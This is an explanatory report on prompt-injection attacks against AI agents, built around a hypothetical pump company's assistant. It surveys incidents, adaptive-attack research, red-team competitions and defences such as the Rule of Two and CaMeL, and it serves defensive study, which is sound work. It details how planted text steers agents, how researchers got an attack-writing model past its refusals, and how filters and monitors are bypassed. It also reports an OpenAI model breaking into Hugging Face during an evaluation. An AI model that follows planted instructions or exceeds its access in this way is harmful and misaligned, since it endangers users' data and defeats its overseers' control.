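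Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it four days later by removing the part of the link that carried the instructions. The Decoder mentions no victims.

Some businesses already use links that open a visitor's assistant with a request filled in. Intrinsec cites Microsoft research into "Summarize with AI" buttons that do this. Along with a request for a summary, the prefilled text includes instructions to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such requests from 31 companies. The companies are trying to win customers rather than steal passwords, but their method still chains two steps. A click puts the company's text into the user's message, and the assistant's memory can then carry it into later conversations. Microsoft's count doesn't measure how often this changes what an assistant recommends.

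### Flaws that vendors leave open

EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and AgentForger all affected services that ran on the vendor's servers, so one change protected every customer. Fixes are slower to reach agents that run on people's own computers, and sometimes there is no fix.

Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* (2026) describes a flaw in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. A company can review a plugin and instruct the agent to use only the reviewed version, but the agents didn't check that they had loaded that version, so an attacker who controlled the plugin's source could substitute other code. The security company AIR found the flaw in May 2026 and built working attacks against all four agents. Anthropic and OpenAI released corrected versions. By mid-September, Microsoft had not, and Google was retiring Gemini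 CLI without fixing the flaw.

### The breach at Cursor

The best-documented chain by a real attacker in 2026 did not involve deceiving a model. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* summarises the account given by Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in coding agent. Fireworks AI had been running models for Cursor.

| Access the attacker held | What the attacker did | Access gained |
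|---|---|---|
| A key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks, which Fireworks exposed | Copied data that the two companies shared | Records of coding-agent sessions, a few containing passwords or other credentials |
| Those credentials | Entered online business tools that Cursor used | Archived code, some support data, and credentials that users had sent to the support team |
| A stolen internal credential | Put an altered copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace | A way onto the computers of up to 5,000 users |
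| Code running on those computers | Tried to install a backdoor | Lasting remote access, wherever the installation succeeded |

The altered extension was available for about 11 hours on 29 October 2026. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that the extension also collected information about developers' machines. Cursor removed it, took the marketplace offline, cancelled the exposed key, replaced credentials and notified the affected users. Unlike the product demonstrations, this attack did real harm, since the attacker stole data and delivered malicious software to customers. Cursor's figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on how many people received the extension, and the number of working backdoors could be much smaller.

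The attacker relied on stolen credentials throughout, so most of this chain could have happened at a company with no language models. The main exception is the session records. A coding agent's context can contain secrets that a programmer pastes into it. Cursor says the records contained credentials for under 0.01% of its customers, but those were enough for the attacker to reach the next step. Dunmoor keeps similar material in its chat logs and case summaries. A thief could find useful passwords there even if the assistant had never read any hostile text.

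Other criminals use credentials stolen from developers' tools in the same way. Thoughtworks cites research by the security company Wiz on the group TeamPCP, which attacked the security scanner Trivy and LiteLLM, software that connects programs to language models. In each case, somebody used the stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud systems.

An AI agent can also be the attacker in a real intrusion. OpenAI accepted responsibility after one of its models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, while looking for test data during an evaluation. The Decoder reports that the model entered through a manipulated dataset and then moved between internal systems. This incident requires a different attacker model from those in which an agent is a confused deputy, because no outsider had turned the agent against its owner.

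### Planted text from real attackers

Real attackers have also planted text for agents. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes a file that the security company Forever found on a customer's computer. Coding agents look in a project's folder for a file of standing instructions, but this one was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user's approval. It looked like engineering guidelines but contained an instruction for OpenAI's agent, Codex, to install a malicious package. Forever's software stopped the attack.

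When Forever's researchers tested the file, Codex ran the malicious code, or a harmless substitute, in over 90% of attempts. This figure assumes that the user has opened Codex in the Downloads folder, and Codex follows such a file only in an already trusted folder. Many users will never meet both conditions. Codex first changed settings for the whole computer, so the attacker's command would also have run in later sessions on unrelated projects.

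The researchers wrote a different file for Claude Code, which sent a user's login token to their server about half the time. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* also attributes token theft to the file on the customer's computer, but Help Net Security's more detailed account attributes it only to the researchers' version. Nobody knows how the original file got onto the computer, but the researchers assume it came from a compromised website.

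Intrinsec also describes Mac malware that contained fake error messages, so that a security analyst using a language model to examine it might think the analysis had failed and give up. Its other example comes from Bitdefender, which found in early February 2026 that roughly 17% of the downloadable OpenClaw agent skills it analysed were malicious. Some installed password-stealing software.

No public report up to December 2026 appears to describe a real attacker who completed the whole sequence in the Dunmoor example: using a system as an ordinary user, planting text in a page it reads, and gaining further access through the system's response. The closest cases match only part of this description.

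| Case | Real attacker? | Hostile text planted for an agent? | Access gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinejection | Intrinsec lists it as research | Yes, in a public bug report | Credentials for publishing software |
| The file in the Downloads folder | Yes | Yes | None confirmed, because security software intervened |
| The breach at Cursor | Yes | No | Internal tools and a way onto users' computers |

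Clinejection is the closest in structure. The makers of Cline, a coding tool, used an agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could file. Text in a report's title got the agent to run commands, which led through the project's automated build system to the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Anyone with those credentials could have sent malicious code to the tool's users. Unlike the Dunmoor customer, the attacker didn't need to question the agent first.

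### How far the threat is still a matter of demonstrations

There is good support for the view that attacks of this kind still exist mostly in researchers' reports. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four attacks on AI agents that appeared within about ten days in July, all from research teams. Intrinsec says that few public reports confidently identify who was behind an attack specific to language models, and that many of the effects on businesses come from ordinary phishing or stolen accounts combined with AI features that have too much access.

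The confirmed losses from misleading a model are also small. Brodt and colleagues give a sum for only one, the $47,000 that somebody persuaded an agent called Freysa to pay out in November 2024. Freysa was a public game in which people competed to make the agent pay. Brodt and colleagues also mention a cryptocurrency bot called aixbt that lost about $100,000, but according to the headline of the news report they cite, a hacker caused that loss by getting into the bot's dashboard.

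Intrinsec counts 20 real incidents and 16 research cases, but it defines a real incident broadly. Of the seven real incidents it lists under indirect prompt injection, excessive permissions and the abuse of tools, only four involved someone trying to exploit people for gain or to hide malware. The other three were a bug that let Copilot summarise confidential emails, a coding agent that deleted a company's database by mistake, and an experiment by AIR.

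The view is probably right about published chains that depend on misleading a model. That doesn't mean such attacks are hard to carry out or that nobody attempts them. Unlike researchers, who want credit for what they find, thieves have every reason to keep quiet, and a victim may never learn how the data got out. The value of a company's statement that it has found no evidence of exploitation depends on what it was able to search. Microsoft runs Copilot's servers, so its statement about EchoLeak is useful evidence, but nobody has a comparable record of what coding agents have done on millions of private computers.

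Known cases may also be few because attackers find other methods more convenient. The person who broke into Cursor had working credentials and didn't need to manipulate a model. As long as companies leave keys exposed, many criminals will use those first. Tenet's test suggests that at least some agents in ordinary use would have followed instructions in a report that a criminal had planted.

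## How much knowledge, effort and adaptation to credit the attacker with

Most hostile text that researchers have found on the public web is crude, and the person who broke into Cursor relied on stolen credentials. Attackers in laboratory experiments are usually better informed and more patient. Testers have to choose which kind of attacker to imitate, and their choice can change the measured attack success rate from almost zero to over 90%.

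### Kerckhoffs's principle and its critics

In an 1883 essay on military ciphers, Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learns how it works, so only the key has to remain secret. Security engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle well beyond ciphers by assuming that the attacker knows the system's design.

The best argument for the principle is that a secret design is hard to replace once it leaks. An army that loses a key can issue a new one quickly, but it may need years to replace a whole cipher system. Language-model systems are worse off because they usually have nothing that corresponds to a key. The system prompt, the tools and the filters are all part of the design, and customers can often learn the gist of the prompt by asking. If Dunmoor's safety depended on nobody knowing how its filter worked, a single former engineer could compromise it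 by describing the filter to others.

The other side points out that real attackers have limited time and plenty of easier targets. Most injections found on the web come from a few dozen templates, and only a minority of the attacks found on GitHub named the target's tools or output fields. A company that prepares for an expert may neglect the exposed passwords that an ordinary criminal would try first. And if an attacker with unlimited resources could eventually defeat every available design, testing against that attacker doesn't help anyone choose a design.

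Kerckhoffs's assumption suits decisions that are hard to reverse, or where a single successful attack does serious harm. One such decision is whether Dunmoor's staff sessions should be able to both read public pages and email tickets to any address. Evidence about ordinary attackers is more useful for estimates, such as how many suspicious tickets staff will have to review next month, or whether a lightweight filter will catch enough to justify its false alarms.

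An attacker's knowledge, money and persistence can vary independently, though the two sides often argue as if they came together. A former engineer may know everything about the assistant but give up after an afternoon, and a criminal group with thousands of accounts may never have read the documentation. Kerckhoffs's principle concerns only what the attacker knows (K in the notation above), not what they can spend (b).

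### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the task

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) varied the attacker's knowledge of the model (white-box or black-box access) separately from knowledge of the victim's situation. A "single-task" attacker knew exactly what the user would ask and which files and addresses the agent would see. A "task-universal" attacker knew only the general kind of work, so needed wording that would succeed across many requests.

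The experiments used AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where an agent handles office files and email, bank transfers, travel bookings and Slack messages. The researchers chose five ordinary requests and four harmful actions from each area and paired every request with every action, which gave 20 pairs per area and 80 in total. They put the attacker's text inside something the agent would read, such as an email. Software then checked whether the agent had carried out the harmful action.

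The white-box attack, GCG, used the model's internals to compute 15 tokens to place before the attacker's request and 15 to place after it. The black-box attack was TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), in which a language model writes candidate texts, receives the agent's replies and tool calls, and revises the most promising candidates.

| Target model | What the attacker knew about the task | Black-box search (TAP) | White-box search (GCG) |
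|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a small open model | The exact task | 44.6% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | Only the kind of work | 45.2% | 24.1% |
| GPT-5 | The exact task | 4.5% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5 | Only the kind of work | 4.7% | Under 1% |

The researchers had no access to GPT-5's weights, so the GCG results for it come from strings computed on open models.

On average, attacks were no less successful when the attacker didn't know the exact task, but success could fall sharply when the area of work was unfamiliar. The researchers developed the task-universal attacks on 18 task pairs from three of the areas and held back travel. TAP's attacks worked almost as well on travel against Qwen3-4B, but failed completely on it against GPT-5. A forum member who wants to attack Dunmoor's assistant may therefore not need to predict the question, but it probably helps to know that the assistant supports customers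 of a pump company.

The wording that worked also differed between the models. Text that claimed special authority or ordered the agent to drop its task often succeeded against Qwen3-4B on the first try. GPT-5 mostly ignored such orders and often asked the user for more details before acting. The attacks that succeeded on GPT-5 looked like the document the agent expected or presented the harmful action as a required step before finishing the user's task.

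Hofer and colleagues followed Kerckhoffs's principle and assumed that every attacker knew the agent's prompt templates and tools, so their experiments don't measure how much that knowledge helps an attacker.

### Why access to the weights did not win

Anyone who has the weights can also run TAP, so the white-box attacker is still at least as strong as the black-box one. The experiment compares two methods of attack.

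GCG decides which tokens to replace using gradients, which estimate how a small change to the input would affect the output. But an attacker has to swap one whole token for another, and the effect may be very different from the estimate. The gradients contributed little or nothing on Slack and office tasks, where GCG succeeded about 25% of the time with them and about 33% of the time when the researchers chose replacements at random and left the rest of the method unchanged.

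GCG also optimized for a less useful objective. It searched for tokens that would make the model begin by agreeing to the request, while TAP used feedback on what the agent did. TAP's prompts could also give a plausible reason for the request, which is hard to do with 30 tokens that look like nonsense.

The result depends on which model writes TAP's texts. The table's figures are for TAP with GPT-5. With the smaller GPT-5-mini, the task-universal version of TAP succeeded in 10.7% of runs on Qwen3-4B, compared with 24.1% for GCG. Black-box search therefore won partly because the attacker had a strong model to help. A larger computing budget might also improve GCG, whose instability the researchers blame for much of the gap. GCG already took about 22 hours on a specialised processor to develop one task-universal attack, compared with 2.4 hours for TAP.

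GCG strings computed on Qwen3-4B worked in 22% to 36% of runs on larger Qwen models. They worked in under 2% of runs on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. An attacker therefore can't count on GCG strings computed on a small open model to work on a leading one. The test covered only GCG strings from one source model, so readable text might transfer differently.

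### How 4.7% and 30% can both be right

Hofer and colleagues report that task-universal TAP succeeded against GPT-5 4.7% of the time and broke 30% of task pairs within four attempts. These figures can't both be correct if an attempt means the same thing in each. If one attempt succeeds on task pair i with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is at most k × pᵢ, whether or not the attempts are independent. Averaged over all pairs, four attempts at 4.7% could therefore break at most 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of them.

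The researchers ran the search four times and tested each resulting attack six times on each of the 80 task pairs, making 24 runs per pair and 1,920 in total. About 90 of those runs, or 4.7%, succeeded. The 30% figure is a share of pairs rather than runs. It counts the 24 pairs for which at least one attempt succeeded, where an attempt is a whole search together with its test runs.

Attacks on those 24 pairs succeeded in an average of just under four of 24 runs, or about 16%. Single-task TAP had nearly the same overall success rate, 4.5%, but broke only about 14% of the pairs, or roughly 11. On those pairs, it succeeded in about a third of runs. An attacker targeting one particular victim might prefer the single-task method if that victim's task is among the vulnerable ones, while an attacker who will accept any victim would do better with the task-universal method.

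Even the 4.7% took more effort than one attempt suggests, because the researchers counted a whole TAP search as one attempt. Each search could try up to 24 new texts per round for up to five rounds.

### Attackers who adapt

A static attacker reuses texts that existed before the defence, while an adaptive attacker keeps changing the text in response to the defence until the attack works. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers. For most of these defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

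| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of the adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | About 90% or more, except 71% for PIGuard |
| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case; 95% for MELON |

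These figures come from different tests and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences that fix the agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because their attack could not have succeeded against such defences in most of the chosen scenarios.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show why static tests are misleading. A standard attack text failed every time, both with no defence and with each of the seven defences tested on this model, so that test can't distinguish a defended system from an undefended one. The adaptive search broke the undefended model in 75% of scenarios and the defended versions in 47% to 81%, depending on the defence.

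The search took little effort by the standards of computer security. Gemini 2.5 Pro suggested changes to the text, and the attacker could send up to 800 queries per scenario. When the search succeeded, the median number of queries ranged from 13 against an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro to 110 against GPT-5 Mini with MELON.

But the attacker also received a lot of feedback, including the agent's outputs and, when there was a filter, the filter's confidence score. Someone posting on a repair forum sees none of this. If they know the target's design and can rent the same model, they could build a copy and run the search there. Knowledge of the design can therefore substitute for observing the victim's system, which is another reason to take Kerckhoffs's principle seriously.

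Attacks on the MELON defence give a rare measurement of how much such knowledge helps. MELON runs the agent a second time on a harmless substitute for the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes any of the same tool calls. With Llama 3.3 70B as the underlying model, the search beat MELON 95% of the time when given the details of how it worked, and still beat it 76% of the time without them. These figures cover one defence on one model, so the gap could be quite different elsewhere.

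Spotlighting, a defence based on prompts, reduced the search's success on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, so Nasr and colleagues go too far when they write that such defences made models no more robust than having no defence. They are more generous to filters, which they think can stop some unsophisticated attackers, but the filter PIGuard did about as well as Spotlighting on the same model, reducing the search's success to 49%. They expect that an attacker with a larger budget would break GPT-5 Mini anyway, and they may be right, but making the attack harder still helps a defender whose likely attackers have small budgets.

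Some of an adaptive attacker's advantage comes from trying again. Dingeto and Leeney measured the effects of retrying and of learning from failures separately in 96 scenarios. Retries raised the success rate by 13.6 percentage points over a single fixed text, and learning from failures added another 8.3. The uncertainty range for the second increase ran from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 21, so most of the measured benefit may have come from retrying.

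### Competitions between human attackers

Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants weren't told which defences they faced, but together they beat every challenge. Both people and the automated search attempted 29 of the scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each of them, while the search succeeded in 69%.

Much of that difference comes from comparing a crowd with a single search. Many people attacked each scenario independently, while the search had one starting point and no restarts. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. The crowd's perfect score is a good reason to think each scenario had a weakness, but it overstates what one attacker would find.

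The competition that Hofer's team cites was much larger. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Attackers had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, leave no sign of it in its final reply. They succeeded 8,648 times, in about 3.2% of attempts. An earlier contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), had a similar success rate, with over 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts.

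In the 2026 competition, attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5 (0.5% of attempts) and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro (8.5%). But the successful attacks on Opus covered 13 of the 37 harmful behaviours in the main rounds. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate against every model, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. This setup credits the attacker with a generous amount of knowledge. The success rates reflect less effort, though, because they average over everyone who entered, including beginners and people repeating the same idea. A skilled attacker could do considerably better than that average.

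The researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on other models. None of those that had worked on the open model Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which suggests that readable attacks developed on a weaker model also often fail on a stronger one. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. An attacker who can practise on the most resistant model may therefore find attacks that work on many models, although 44 is a small sample.

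### One attempt or many

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Many of the detailed figures come from Anthropic, whose tests vary the number of attempts and the agent's environment. The Opus 4.5 row below comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the rows for Opus 4.6 and 4.8 come from VentureBeat's reports on their system cards. The Opus 5 results come from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

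| Model | Environment | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Benchmark by the security company Gray Swan | 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% at one attempt, 78.6% within 200; 57.1% within 200 with extra safeguards |
| Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, against an adaptive attacker | 7.03% at one attempt; 2.09% with extra safeguards |
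| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's general benchmark | 0.2% at one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
| Opus 5 | Web browsing | 0% across 129 scenarios |

On the same general benchmark, attackers allowed up to 15 attempts succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) states that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it reports, but also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

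A one-attempt rate estimates the risk from an attacker who plants one text that will be read once and can't revise it. It also predicts the average number of incidents when many unrelated attackers each try once. A many-attempt rate estimates how likely an attacker who can keep trying is to get in. Anyone can submit 15 tickets to Dunmoor, so the 15-attempt figure is more relevant for tickets.

The second figure can't be calculated from the first. If each attempt succeeded independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

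1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If attempts were independent, Opus 4.5's one-attempt rate of 4.7% would imply a 38% success rate over 10 attempts, not far above the reported 33.6%, and over 99% for 100 attempts, where the reported figure is 63%. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder than others, so further attempts mostly break the easy ones again. Extrapolating from the one-attempt rate alone would therefore have greatly overestimated a persistent attacker's success.

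Some published tests give the attacker many attempts but report the success rate per attempt. In a browser test, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment and reported that 1.4% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher.

Comparing results across system cards is also risky. The coding tests for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 probably used different attacks, so the much worse results for Opus 4.8 may not mean that it was far weaker. The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is more convincing because Gray Swan's benchmark gives figures for both models. Attackers broke Opus 4.8 within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time. But Gray Swan also ran the competition that Dziemian's team describes, and gave each developer the attacks on its own models to help improve them. Later models may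 therefore resist familiar kinds of attack better than new ones.

### Tiers of resources, and what capable models change

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the US research organisation RAND sorted attackers into five tiers by their resources. From weakest to strongest, the tiers are amateurs; professional criminals looking for easy targets; organised crime groups and insiders; the routine operations of leading state cyber agencies; and those agencies' highest-priority operations. RAND designed the tiers for the theft of model weights, but a company can also use them to say how strong an attacker it means to withstand.

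A tier combines money, staff, time, skill and access. Capable models make some kinds of skill easier to obtain, but they don't supply the rest. When Hofer's team replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the writer of task-universal attacks, success against GPT-5 rose from 0.4% to 4.7%, and the person running the search didn't need to get any better at deceiving a model. Safety training hindered the work somewhat, because the writing model sometimes refused or wrote a text that warned its target about the attack. The team roughly halved these problems by presenting the job as an authorised security assessment and adjusting the scoring.

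Models also make ordinary software bugs easier to find, and an attacker may use these bugs alongside planted text. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic's model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Finding a published flaw is probably easier than finding a new one, and an attacker still has to exploit any flaw the model finds.

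Who benefits depends on who can use the model. Anthropic restricts direct access to Mythos to vetted users, and the public version, Fable, blocks requests to write exploits. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Fable 5.1 says that every user can use it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Defenders use the same abilities, and a Mozilla engineer told Help Net Security that the bugs remaining in the Firefox browser have become fewer and subtler with each round of work with Claude.

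Language models probably change the lower tiers of attacker most. State agencies could already pay skilled people to write convincing text and search for bugs, so they mostly gain speed. An amateur gains abilities that used to require a professional. Criminals already advertise injection tools. Models don't give an attacker a job at the target company or a staff member's login. Dunmoor should therefore assume that even an amateur can write a plausible post about a jammed impeller and revise it dozens of times by testing it on a copy of the assistant, but it doesn't have to assume that the amateur has bribed one of its engineers.

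## Which defences stop which attacker

Dunmoor's login check stops a customer who asks for someone else's orders, but not a forum post that enters a staff session. Anyone who claims that a defence works therefore also needs to say which attackers it stops, which it doesn't affect, and what its drawbacks are.

| Defence | Black-box user | Training-data poisoner | Retrieval poisoner | Chaining adversary | Main cost |
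|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and rate limits | Slow down bulk copying, but not attacks that need few queries | No effect | No effect | Little effect | Delays for busy customers |
| Data provenance | No effect | Catches data altered after indexing, but not data that was hostile from the start | Tells other controls which text came from outside | The same, if the labels survive between sessions | Record-keeping, and the loss of some harmless data |
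| Input filters and trained resistance | Stop crude jailbreaks | Remove some backdoor text, but few false claims | Stop crude injections, but not false facts | Force the attacker to make more attempts | False alarms and some lost helpfulness |
| Human approval | Stops some unauthorised actions, but not forbidden text | Stops a triggered action if the reviewer notices it | Stops harmful actions that look wrong | Fails if the action looks routine | Staff time and fatigue |
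| Least privilege | Protects other people's data, but doesn't stop forbidden text | Limits what a triggered model can do | Limits what planted instructions can achieve, but not false facts | Stops the chain if it covers every route | Lost features |
| Separating untrusted content from decisions about actions | Little effect, because the design trusts the user's request | Keeps triggers in outside text away from the planner, but not triggers in the request | Stops planted instructions from adding actions, but not false facts | Fails if outside text later reaches a planner as a request | Slower work and more failed tasks |

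### Limits, provenance and filters

Account checks and rate limits apply only to people who log in, so they don't affect someone who publishes a web page. They also barely affect an adversary who chains attacks, because that adversary needs to ask only a few ordinary questions.

Provenance is a record of where data came from. While a system is running, it is mostly useful to other controls, such as a rule against emailing any address that came from a web page. It identifies a source but doesn't show that the source is honest. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (Lee, Chang and colleagues, 2026) examines a draft web standard that lets pages offer tools to a visitor's agent. A site's own code and its advertisers' scripts have the same permissions, so a hostile advert could replace or remove the site's tools. The researchers had the browser give each script an unforgeable credential for the tools it registers,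 which cut the success rate of these attacks from 100% to 0%. However, a hostile script that registers its own tool also gets a valid credential.

Their system also uses a second model, which has no access to tools, to inspect what the pages supply. It blocked all 80 injections in tool descriptions and 78 of 80 in tool results. In the other two cases, the agent called a hostile tool before the inspection finished. The second model is a filter, since any text that passes inspection goes on to the agent that can act. Lee and colleagues found that an attacker who knew the design could still get past it.

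Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, calls a filter that catches 99% of attacks useless, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. This is right about the adaptive attackers who beat most published filters. It is too harsh if Dunmoor mostly faces people copying old injections, because the filter would stop nearly all of those attacks. False alarms may then be the bigger problem. Nakibly and Babo found about one attack per 3.3 million items on GitHub. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flagged one item in 1,000 would raise about 3,300 false alarms for every real attack.

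### Human approval and least privilege

A person who approves each action can stop an attack that the filters missed, but only if they notice something wrong. Willison worries that people who see constant requests for permission will start agreeing to everything. He points out that even the security researcher Troy Hunt fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Lee and colleagues therefore ask the user only about the riskiest category of action. Some products are also moving towards fewer requests. Willison reports in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Anthropic has made Claude Code's auto mode, which interrupts the user less often, the default on several plans.

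An approval also covers only the action that the reviewer sees. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer cases and drafts replies. Even if a reviewer must approve each reply before the agent sends it, the agent has already read sensitive records, and those records could still leave by another permitted path.

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its task needs. OpenAI recommends setting that access by task as well as by agent. In its example, an agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a new contract.

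OpenAI also suggests working out the "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing an agent can do before somebody else has to make a decision. In a Dunmoor staff session, that could be emailing every customer record to a stranger. If each session could open only the ticket that the staff member was working on, the maximum would be emailing that one ticket. The attack would be just as likely to work, but the attacker would gain much less. But staff could no longer ask the assistant whether other customers had reported the same fault.

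### Three conditions for data theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three properties that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers demonstrated the attack, and says that vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the agent's route for sending data out.

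Dunmoor's staff sessions have all three properties. A customer's session has private data (the customer's own orders) and reads web pages, but it can send email only to the customer. Data could still leave through the search tool if that tool opens any address the model writes, because the address can contain the data, as in ShadowLeak. To check for the third property, Dunmoor's engineers need a list of everything the software sends or loads, including the images in an answer.

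The three conditions are also less useful when the attacker is the user. A customer who got the assistant to open someone else's record could read it on the screen, and Dunmoor can't remove the assistant's ability to reply. Dunmoor can only keep other people's data out of the session, as the login check does.

The conditions cover only theft, so an agent can lack one of them and still delete files or give dangerous advice.

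### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends Willison's idea to other kinds of harm. It gives three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these properties within a session. If it needs all three and can't start a new session with a fresh context, it shouldn't act without supervision, such as human approval.

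Meta applies the rule to an email assistant that an attacker tries to turn against its owner with a spam message. The designers could let it read mail only from trusted senders (leaving B and C), keep it away from real data (leaving A and C), or let it send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (leaving A and B).

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (simonw, 2025) called the rule the best practical advice available while no reliable defence against prompt injection exists. In a later addition, quoted in a discussion of that piece, he objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent with that combination reads hostile text and can change things, so it may do damage even without access to private data. Meta writes in its own post that the rule doesn't deal with less serious outcomes, such as misinformation in an answer,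 and that a design can satisfy the rule and still fail.

Dunmoor's staff sessions have all three properties, so they break the rule. Customer sessions are harder to judge. In those, the assistant sends mail only to the customer, which fits Meta's exception for trusted recipients, but it also changes state by updating tickets and case summaries.

Suppose Dunmoor's engineers comply by splitting the staff work between two kinds of session. A research session reads forums and adds repair advice to the case summary, but can't open customer records (A and C). A support session opens records and sends mail (B and C). It has no web search, and the software shows ticket text to staff without passing it to the model. The model does read the case summary, which the engineers trust because the assistant wrote it.

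A hostile forum post could get the research session to copy an instruction into the summary. Days later, a support session reads the summary, follows the instruction and emails customer records to the attacker. The engineers judged each session alone and found only two of the three properties, but the sessions have all three when combined because the support session reads the research session's summary.

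Under Meta's rule, a note copied from a forum is still an untrustworthy input, so a careful engineer would count the support session as having property A as well. A fresh context doesn't remove that property if the software then loads the old note into it, but this is easy to miss because the rule applies "within a session" and allows a fresh context as a way to comply.

Engineers can find such chains by labelling data stores as well as sessions. A store is untrusted if a session with property A can write free text to it, and any session that reads an untrusted store has property A. Engineers apply both rules repeatedly until no label changes. At Dunmoor, the summary becomes untrusted, so the support session that reads it has all three properties.

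This method soon marks most of a company's data stores as untrusted, so engineers also need a safe way to pass information between sessions. Dunmoor could have the research session choose from a fixed list of 32 repair procedures instead of writing a note. That choice carries at most 5 bits and can't contain an instruction to send email. A hostile post could still get the session to choose the wrong procedure.

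### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

The "dual LLM" pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, pairs a privileged model that can use tools but never sees untrusted text with a quarantined model that reads the untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out a gap in this pattern in their 2025 paper on CaMeL. If the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes, the quarantined model has to find the address. An attacker who can write in the notes may get it to return a different address, and the privileged model will send the document there.

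CaMeL keeps the two models and adds ordinary software that runs the plan and checks it:

1. The privileged model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program that sets out the steps.
2. An interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. It stores their results as variables without showing them to the privileged model.
3. When a step requires reading untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model, which returns a value such as an email address.
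4. The interpreter labels every value with its sources and with who may read it. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, a policy written as ordinary code checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. The system can also ask the user to decide.

Suppose a Dunmoor staff member asks the assistant to find advice on a jammed impeller and email it to the customer. The program searches the web, has the quarantined model summarise the results, looks up the customer's address and sends the summary. An instruction on a forum page can't add a step that opens other tickets, because the privileged model wrote the program before the page was fetched. If the program had taken the address from the page, the address would be labelled as coming from there, and a policy could block the email.

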